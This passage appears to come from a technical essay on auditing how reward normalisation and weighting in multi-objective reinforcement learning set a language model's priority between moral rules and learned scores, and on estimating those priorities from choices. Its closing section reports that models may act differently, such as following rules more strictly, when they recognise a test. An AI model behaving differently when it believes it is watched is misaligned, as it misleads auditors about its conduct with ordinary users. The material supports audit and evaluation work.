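adjusted weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

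Here s is the average reward, rescaled so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1, and γ controls how strongly the method reduces the weight of rewards that are close to their maximum. The method is called SA-MRPO, and the main comparison uses γ = 0.75.

The two factors differ when a reward gets stuck below its maximum. If nearly every response has a learned score of 0.4 out of 1, the coefficient of variation is close to zero and SAW cuts that reward's weight. SA-MRPO keeps most of the weight, because 60% of the range is still unused. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the unused range may not be reachable.

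Both methods could be dangerous for a moral rule, a case that neither paper tests. Nearly all responses usually follow a rule against something serious, and that is when these methods discount it. Suppose 99% of responses follow the rule, the average learned score is halfway up its range, and the stated weights are equal. SA-MRPO multiplies the rule's weight by about 0.03 and the learned score's by about 0.59, which gives the learned score 19 times the rule's weight. In a group of 16, a lone rule-breaker would get a positive advantage if its learned score were just 0.2 standard deviations above the group's average. Under plain GDPO, it could never get a positive advantage. Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee that objectives the model has already met will stay met. Designers who use either method should exempt moral rules from the discount.

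### Correlated rewards

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) and effective weights both rely on the fact that the variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts. When two rewards rise and fall together within a group, the standard deviation of the total is larger, and because GRPO divides by it, the training signal is smaller. When the rewards conflict, the signal is larger. Hu and colleagues consider this effect useful, but a reward on a large scale can swamp it. In their example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of the total, although that reward is nearly unrelated to the other two.

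Their method replaces the covariances in GRPO's divisor with correlations, which have no scale, and leaves the weighted total in the numerator unchanged. The stated weights therefore keep their meaning when training compares responses to the same prompt. A weight also no longer cancels out when only one reward differs, because the divisor is then about 1 regardless of the weight. But by their formula, the divisor falls almost to zero when two rewards are perfectly opposed within a group, so a few prompts with extreme conflicts could have an outsized effect on training.

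An auditor needs to know which of these methods a developer used, because each gives the stated weight a different meaning:

| Method | What it does to the rewards | What a stated weight sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides the weighted total by its spread in the group | An exchange rate in the rewards' own units, but the weight can cancel when one reward varies |
| GDPO | Divides each reward by its own spread, then applies the weights | An exchange rate in standard deviations, which changes from group to group |
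| SAW | Applies a factor based on relative spread to GRPO or GDPO | A starting point that changes at every step |
| SA-MRPO | Applies a factor based on unused range to GDPO | A starting point that shrinks as the reward fills up |
| CorrGRPO | Divides the weighted total by a figure based on correlations | An exchange rate in the rewards' own units |

### Where the papers disagree

Each paper reports that its own method did best overall, but their comparisons of the older methods differ. Liu and colleagues found GDPO better than GRPO on tool calling with both model sizes. He and colleagues, using a later version of the same benchmark, found GDPO better with the small model (33.8% against 32.6%) and worse with the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%). In the coding tests of Hu and colleagues, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points of each other on average for the three smaller models, and GDPO was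 1.6 points ahead for the largest. CorrGRPO beat the better of the two by 0.8 to 2.6 points at every size. Hu and colleagues also report a better balance between usefulness and security in agents that must resist malicious instructions, which is the closest any of these tests comes to a moral conflict.

Wang and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer maths problems correctly and briefly, using two or three seeds (separate training runs with different random choices) for each method. The table gives the average accuracy on four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across seeds.

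| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

With the same two rewards, GRPO and GDPO both left the model less accurate and much briefer than it was before training, but by very different amounts. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is about one standard deviation, so the evidence for preferring it is weak. Against GDPO on maths with a length limit, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons but went over the limit more often in 10 of them.

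The choice between these methods is still open, but the papers together are good evidence that the normalisation step can change a model's priorities more than a moderate weight change can. In the table above, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised accuracy by nine points. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, halving the weight on length moved accuracy on AIME by about two points.

### Predicting conflict from the training data

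Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand whether two objectives will conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two predictors that need little compute. One is the conflict rate, which they counted over pairs of responses in the training data. The other is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on responses the model produced before this training.

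The researchers paired helpfulness with seven other objectives and trained models at several weightings of each pair, using a method that learns directly from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. Human annotators scored the HelpSteer dataset, and GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback. Verbosity appears twice because the researchers trained towards both longer and shorter responses.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weights at which both improved |
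|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | 0.98 | all |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | 0.91 | all |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | −0.16 | one |
| Less verbosity (HelpSteer) | 77.4% | 0.16 | none |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | 0.85 | none |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | 0.88 | none |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | 0.81 | none |

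On HelpSteer, both predictors worked fairly well. On UltraFeedback, the high correlations suggested that the objectives would improve together, but every trained model scored worse on the second objective at every weight. UltraFeedback's conflict rates of 16% to 19% were close to the 20% for complexity, so they were at least a weak sign of mixed results.

The apparent conflict on UltraFeedback arose at least partly because the models had started to write long, repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a limit on repetition, the average length fell by more than half and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. On HelpSteer, limiting repetition hardly changed the scores. Tsoi and Dönmez don't claim that this settles the matter, because the new answers differed in wording and content as well as length, and the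 same reward model scored both sets.

The experiment can't show whether AI annotation is unreliable for this purpose, because the two datasets also used different base models, prompts and objectives. Each result comes from a single seed, and the reward model that scored the answers was trained on data that included both datasets. The safer conclusion is that an auditor who sees two objectives conflict should check the length and repetition of the outputs before attributing the conflict to the weights.

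### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Two 2026 studies take the pair of objectives closest to a moral blend and retrain models with different weights on each. Both train on preference pairs instead of an explicit rule, so neither tests a rule component directly.

Tsoi and Dönmez trained a 7-billion-parameter model at six weights, from harmlessness alone to helpfulness alone. As the weight on helpfulness rose, average helpfulness scores rose and average harmlessness scores worsened, as intended. They also tried to approximate models at intermediate weights without training, by averaging the learned changes of the two neighbouring models. The merged models came closer to directly trained models than the nearest existing model did on harmlessness but not on helpfulness, where they missed by a wide margin at a weight of 0.9. Merging could help an auditor decide which weights to train next, but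 it could not replace the training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained four small models with three algorithms at five weightings of the objectives. Two of the algorithms are existing methods that combine the objectives by weight. The third, RACO, is their own and adjusts each update when the two objectives conflict. Separate judge models scored the responses. At high weights on harmlessness, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than the others and much more helpful. The stated weights were the same, so the algorithm accounts for the difference in priorities.

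RACO builds on CAGrad, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues used to protect the training of their components. Chen and colleagues found that plain CAGrad can override stated weights. In a summarisation task with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it gave a large part of its correction to the objective with the lower weight. RACO limits each objective's share of the correction to its stated weight, which improved results, most clearly at extreme weights.

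The judge models in this study come from the same project as the training data, so they may share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. That is a better independent check, and it was less favourable to RACO in places, with RACO winning as few as 43% of comparisons against one existing method.

### The audit procedure

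An auditor with access to the training code can combine these lessons into a procedure:

1. **Write down the whole training formula.** Record the weights, each reward's range, any clipping or conditioning, the normalisation method and the algorithm that applies the updates. If the method changes the weights during training, save their values at every step.
2. **Log each reward separately throughout training.** For every step, keep each reward's average, its worst values and the share of prompts on which the responses differ in that reward.
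3. **Log the conflicts.** In each group, find pairs of responses where one follows the rule and the other breaks it with a higher learned score. Record which of the two got the higher advantage.
4. **Retrain at several weights,** with at least three seeds for each.
5. **Train on each reward alone,** with the same data and settings.
6. **Evaluate every model with measures that were not training rewards,** including a set of conflict cases.

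Step 3 gives the rule's win rate in the training signal, which an auditor can compare with the win rate implied by the stated weights. If the rule wins 90% of conflicts under the stated weights but 40% under the advantages, normalisation has lowered the rule's priority. If the advantages favour the rule but the finished model still breaks it, the cause is something else, perhaps too few conflicts during training. The win rate may also change during a run, so the auditor should plot it by training step.

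The weights in step 4 should be far apart. Liu and colleagues varied theirs by a factor of four and saw little change, so it makes sense to keep halving the weight until behaviour clearly changes. Each weight needs several seeds because the effects can be small. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was around two points for the better methods. With three seeds at each weight, the standard error of a difference is then about 1.6 points, so a difference below about three points is weak evidence. Five weights and two single-reward runs, with three seeds each, come to 21 training runs. If that is too many, an auditor can run the sweep on a smaller model, as long as someone confirms the main result at full size.

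The single-reward runs in step 5 show what each reward can achieve without the other. Mu and colleagues included one such run, on the helpfulness score alone. Suppose a model trained only on the learned score follows the rule in 60% of conflict cases, one trained only on the rule follows it in 98%, and the blended model follows it in 94%. The blended model closes 34 of the 38 points between the two single-reward models, or 89% of the gap. The same calculation for helpfulness might show that it closes 80% of the gap from the rule-only model to the learned-only model. The two figures don't have to add up to 100%. When both are high, the rewards are mostly compatible and the weights matter little.

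Step 6 protects against a model that has learned to satisfy the reward's scorer instead of the goal. Besides using a second judge and some human review, the auditor should measure properties that were not rewarded. Tsoi and Dönmez found their confound by counting words and repeated phrases. In Zhu and colleagues' image task, the models were rewarded only for format and accuracy, and their written reasoning grew steadily shorter during training. Reward logs would not have recorded that change.

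## Inferring priorities from behaviour alone

Many auditors have no training code or score logs. They can only give the system situations and record its choices, as an outside researcher does with a commercial chatbot. Those choices are enough to estimate an exchange rate, because a system that accepts a violation for a learned lead of 1 will choose differently from one that needs a lead of 2.

The auditor still needs a score for how good each option is apart from the rule, ideally from a copy of the learned component. Human ratings or another model's scores can serve instead, but the estimated rate will then be in their units, and the auditor has to convert it before comparing it with w_R / w_M.

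### Paired scenarios

A paired scenario consists of two versions of a situation that differ in one factor. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for medical advice and reply A is more useful than reply B. Neither reply breaks a rule in the first version, but in the second, A also reveals another patient's name. If the chatbot picks A in the first version and B in the second, the violation changed the choice.

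A single pair tests the rule at only one learned gap. In the ten-case formula, adding a violation to A reverses the choice when A leads by 0.6 but not when it leads by 1.4. So the auditor should test several learned gaps, each with and without a violation.

Crossing them also makes the rule and the learned score vary independently. Suppose that in every scenario the rule-breaking option also had a learned score exactly 0.8 lower. A system that followed only the rule and one that followed only the learned score would make the same choices, and no amount of data could distinguish them. *Value Entanglement* (2026) avoids this problem in testing whether language models confuse moral value with other kinds of value. It uses 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that grammar and morality are unrelated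 across the 68 sentences.

Researchers have also applied conjoint analysis, which varies many attributes at once, to language models. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) use dilemmas from an earlier online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. For each of nine attributes, such as whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, they calculate the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when that attribute changes.

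The effect is easy to interpret and doesn't assume a particular formula, but it isn't an exchange rate. Suppose the learned leads in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and the true exchange rate is 1. Adding a violation to the leading option then reverses half of the choices. If the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 4, it reverses a quarter, although the system is the same.

### A choice model

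To estimate the exchange rate, the auditor can fit a model of how the probability of choosing A depends on the two gaps:

P(A) = σ(β_R·ΔR + β_M·ΔM)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Logistic regression finds the β_R and β_M that make the observed choices most probable. If A breaks the rule and B doesn't, the system is equally likely to pick either when ΔM equals β_R / β_M, so that ratio is the estimated exchange rate. Larger coefficients mean more consistent choices, and doubling both leaves the rate unchanged.

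Suppose an auditor runs 100 separate conflicts on a trained model, 20 at each of five learned leads:

| Learned lead of the rule-breaking option | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model broke the rule, out of 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |

The regression gives about 5.5 for both coefficients, so the estimated rate is 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.91 to 1.09. If the developer had stated weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which imply a rate of 1.5, these choices would be inconsistent with them.

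The interval has to be calculated for the ratio itself. A simple way to do this is the bootstrap. The auditor draws scenarios at random with replacement, refits the model, records the ratio, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the ratios. The auditor should draw whole scenarios, not individual answers, because 20 answers to the same scenario aren't 20 independent tests. If the interval is very wide, β_M is probably close to zero, which means the choices hardly respond to the learned score and there is no meaningful rate to estimate.

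The choice of leads matters as much as the number of conflicts. If the auditor had used the same 100 conflicts to test leads of 0.2 and 1.8, the interval would be nearly four times as wide. There would also be almost a 30% chance that the model followed the rule every time at 0.2 and broke it every time at 1.8, which would make the regression fail.

### What the ten cases reveal

The regression fails in this way on the ten-case example. Case 8, where the rule wins against a lead of 0.6, shows that the exchange rate is above 0.6. Case 9, where the rule loses to a lead of 1.4, shows that it is below 1.4. Case 10 shows only that it is below 1.6, and the other seven cases fit any positive weights. So the choices place the rate between 0.6 and 1.4 but can't narrow it further.

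Any pair of coefficients with a ratio in the range predicts all ten choices correctly. Multiplying both by ten moves every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1, which improves the fit. This is true however large the coefficients already are, so no finite values fit best. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable, and software typically gives a warning or huge coefficients with even larger standard errors.

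Some software avoids the problem by penalising large coefficients, which gives a finite answer that can look like a real estimate. On the ten cases, the ratio approaches 0.9 as the penalty shrinks, but it would approach 0.8 if the learned gap in case 3 were 0.2 instead of 0.3. The 0.9 therefore depends on a case in which the rule plays no part, so the auditor should report the range of 0.6 to 1.4 instead.

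New cases with leads near 1 narrow the range quickly. The system follows the rule at a lead of 0.9, where the weighted lead is 0.45, and breaks it at 1.1, where the weighted lead is 0.55. Those two cases cut the range from 0.6–1.4 to 0.9–1.1, and leads of 0.95 and 1.05 would halve it. A new conflict with a lead of 0.3 or 3 would not narrow the range.

The same idea works when the auditor doesn't know in advance where the close calls are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a score to each outcome, and then asked more questions about rarely compared pairs with similar scores. The resulting scores predicted the models' choices better than scores fitted using the same number of random questions.

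### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this approach to sequences of decisions by looking for a reward that would explain the system's behaviour. For a blended objective, the auditor guesses the weights, works out the best behaviour under them, compares it with what the system did, and adjusts the guess until the two match.

The choice model is the special case in which decisions have no later consequences. When they do, the auditor has to replace the immediate gaps with differences in the component Q-values. Otherwise the regression would treat the chatbot's clarifying question as evidence only about the learned score, even though the question led to a rule-breaking answer.

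However, behaviour never determines the reward uniquely. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any record of choices. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change any decision. These two ambiguities are easy to recognise, but others are more troublesome. As the weight sweep showed, the ten choices are the same at any rule weight between 0.375 and 0.583, so a developer who had used 0.4 could state a weight of 0.5 and truthfully report that the behaviour agreed with it.

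More data shrinks that interval but can't rule out every alternative. A system with no rule component could have a learned model that has absorbed the rule, so that it scores each rule-breaking option exactly 1 point lower than the auditor's copy of the learned score does. That system would rank options by M + R, as the equal-weight blend does, and make the same choice in every possible case. The difference matters when the rule changes, because the blend's developer can edit the rule component, while the other system's developer has to retrain the model.

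Decisions made in sequence add another kind of ambiguity. If Φ assigns a number to each situation, with 0 at the end of the sequence, then adding γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to every reward, where γ is the discount factor, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Over the whole sequence, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(first situation), which no choice can affect. With no discounting, for example, a reward that takes away 5 points when a car enters a busy street and returns them when it leaves produces the same best behaviour as one that does neither. An auditor who inferred the first reward might report an aversion to busy streets that the designer never built in.

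A clear mismatch between the estimated rate and the stated weights is good evidence against the stated weights, at least when both use the same units. Agreement shows only that the stated weights are among the rewards that fit the system's behaviour.

### Exchange rates in language models

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and gave 23 language models forced choices between pairs of them. Their choice model gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation, and the probability of choosing one outcome over another depends on the difference between the two utilities.

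To get exchange rates, they asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b. Quantities of two goods are equivalent when their fitted utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If the curves have different slopes, the exchange rate changes with quantity, so a single figure such as ten to one is a simplification.

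The study provides substantial evidence that these choices have structure. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utilities also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, changed the phrasing or put unrelated software logs in front of them. But the researchers asked models what they prefer rather than observing what they do. When they asked open-ended questions, even the largest models picked their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

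*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) presents the main challenge to fixed exchange rates. It varied the task in which models chose between two outcomes, for example by having them write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, the models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. In a separate test of which countries the models favoured, rankings differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, was the most sensitive to context.

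A shift of that size would change every conclusion about the ten cases. If the exchange rate rose from 1 to 2.47, the rule would win all three conflicts, and if it instead fell to 0.40, the rule would win none. Trhlik and colleagues also found that asking the question without a task is a distinct context, not an average of the others. I think this is the more serious problem for an auditor, because a question without a task is the easiest test to run and the least like real use. An auditor should estimate the rate separately for each important use and report how far the estimates differ.

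### Checking whether a weighted sum is the right model

The choice model assumes that the system adds up its considerations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested this on ten models with 29,134 choices about which of two people is morally better. They first rated 229 single acts using Elo, the system that ranks chess players from wins and losses, and then rated 160 invented people who had each done two of those acts.

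The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of the people who did them, so adding is a fair approximation. But in every model, someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong outranked someone with two minor virtues, even though the sums were nearly equal. The average difference was small, at 35 Elo points (about a 55% win rate on the usual scale), but it would bias an estimate based mostly on extreme cases.

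The researchers simulated a judge that always adds the ratings exactly, ran it through the same procedure as the models, and recovered a slope of 0.973 instead of the correct 1. They used this discrepancy to correct the models' slopes, raising their average from 0.862 to 0.889. Auditors should run a similar check by simulating a system with a known exchange rate, putting it through the planned scenarios, and seeing whether the regression recovers that rate.

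Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a weaker assumption, that more of a good thing should never make an option less attractive. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose the ladder statement less often as the statement improved. This test uses the same logic as the monotonicity check on a weight sweep, except that the scenario varies and the weights stay fixed.

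| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size, which is at odds with the trend Mazeika and colleagues reported. Both results can hold, because choices among fixed statements can be free of cycles while choices among new variations are erratic. The test is strict in that one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model that always rejects the ladder statement passes. An audit should include at least five or six learned gaps. If the rule loses at a lead of 1, wins at 1.2 and loses again at 1.4, one exchange rate is a poor summary of the system, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

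*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model can give inconsistent answers because it switches between several rankings. Suppose a chatbot applied a rate of 0.6 in half of its runs and 1.4 in the other half. A regression on evenly spread gaps would give a rate of about 1, which the chatbot never uses. A sign of the switching would be a violation rate that stays near 50% for every gap between 0.6 and 1.4 instead of rising steadily.

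### What models say and what they choose

Asking the system for its priorities would be much easier than inferring them from its behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses terms from economics for these two kinds of evidence. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared the values models say they prioritise with the values their choices favour. Their test, LitmusValues, uses 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions supports one or more of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care. A model's choices count as wins for the values supporting the chosen action and losses for those supporting the other, and these results give each value an Elo rating. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7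 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but privacy ranked first in their choices.

Overall, the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings would often give correlations of that size, so the result is evidence that the stated ranking was uninformative, not that it was reversed. The revealed ranking can also mislead, because an action often supports several values and all of them get credit when it wins. A value can therefore rise in the ranking because it often appears alongside the values that drove the choice. The same problem arises when a rule and a learned score vary together.

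Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran the same dilemmas on 24 models and found that the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow. When models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the general questions but still had to pick an action in the dilemmas, the correlation between the two for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model appear to have a priority it doesn't have. But a deployed system usually has to act, so for an audit of behaviour I'd keep the forced choice and separately record how often the system avoids choosing when it can.

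Developers also state priorities in writing. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as following a user's instructions and giving accurate business advice. They gave the requests to 12 models and scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each reply favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

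Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave. All five broke the specification on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Some of these failures happened because the specification contradicts itself. For instance, it requires models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts information that could cause harm. Where the specification conflicts like this, there is no stated priority to compare with the models' choices, and an auditor should report that before estimating anything.

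The study also shows how hard it is to score compliance with a rule from free text. The three language models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time. If an auditor uses such a judge to decide which options break the rule, its errors blur the difference between compliant and rule-breaking options. The estimate of β_R will then usually be too small, making the rule look weaker than it is.

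### Option order, wording and test recognition

A model's choice can also depend on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter whatever it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders made their fitted utilities predict choices better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) formally requires that an option's value not depend on its label, so an indifferent model should give each label half of the probability.

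Ignoring the order of the options can badly distort an estimated exchange rate. The choice model can account for order with a constant β_0 for the option listed first. If β_R and β_M are both 5.5 and β_0 is 1.1, an indifferent model picks the first option 75% of the time. The correct rate is 1, but a regression without β_0 gives (5.5 − 1.1) / 5.5, or 0.8, if the rule-breaking option always comes first, and 1.2 if it always comes second. Presenting every scenario in both orders and including β_0 in the regression corrects this. Fitting each order separately, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does for 126 pairs of moral vignettes, also shows whether a model ranks its principles differently when the order changes, which averaging would hide.

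Khan (2025) argues in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results of surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares can be artefacts of test design. Narrow experiments can also support a selective account. A reasonable safeguard is to fix several slightly different wordings of each scenario in advance, use all of them, and resample wordings as well as scenarios in the bootstrap.

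A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, measured this by adding an opening sentence saying the prompt was part of an evaluation. This sentence made models mention the test more often and greatly reduced the bias. Without it, most models' written reasoning showed little or no clear sign that they had noticed the test.

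The researchers conclude that hidden awareness probably wasn't causing the bias, since the note should then have made no difference. The same result is a warning for auditors of rules, because a chatbot that realises it is being tested could follow the rule more strictly than it does with ordinary users, which would make its estimated exchange rate too high.

The auditor can run every scenario with and without such a note and compare the two rates. If the rate rises from 1 to 2 with the note, the model's priorities depend on whether it thinks someone is checking, and the rate without the note is the better guide to ordinary use. If the rate doesn't change, the model may behave the same way in both settings, or it may have recognised the test even without the note. The model's written reasoning only partly helps to tell these apart, because a model can notice a test without writing that down.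 Scenarios taken from real use, with the details changed as little as possible, make it less likely that the model recognised the test.
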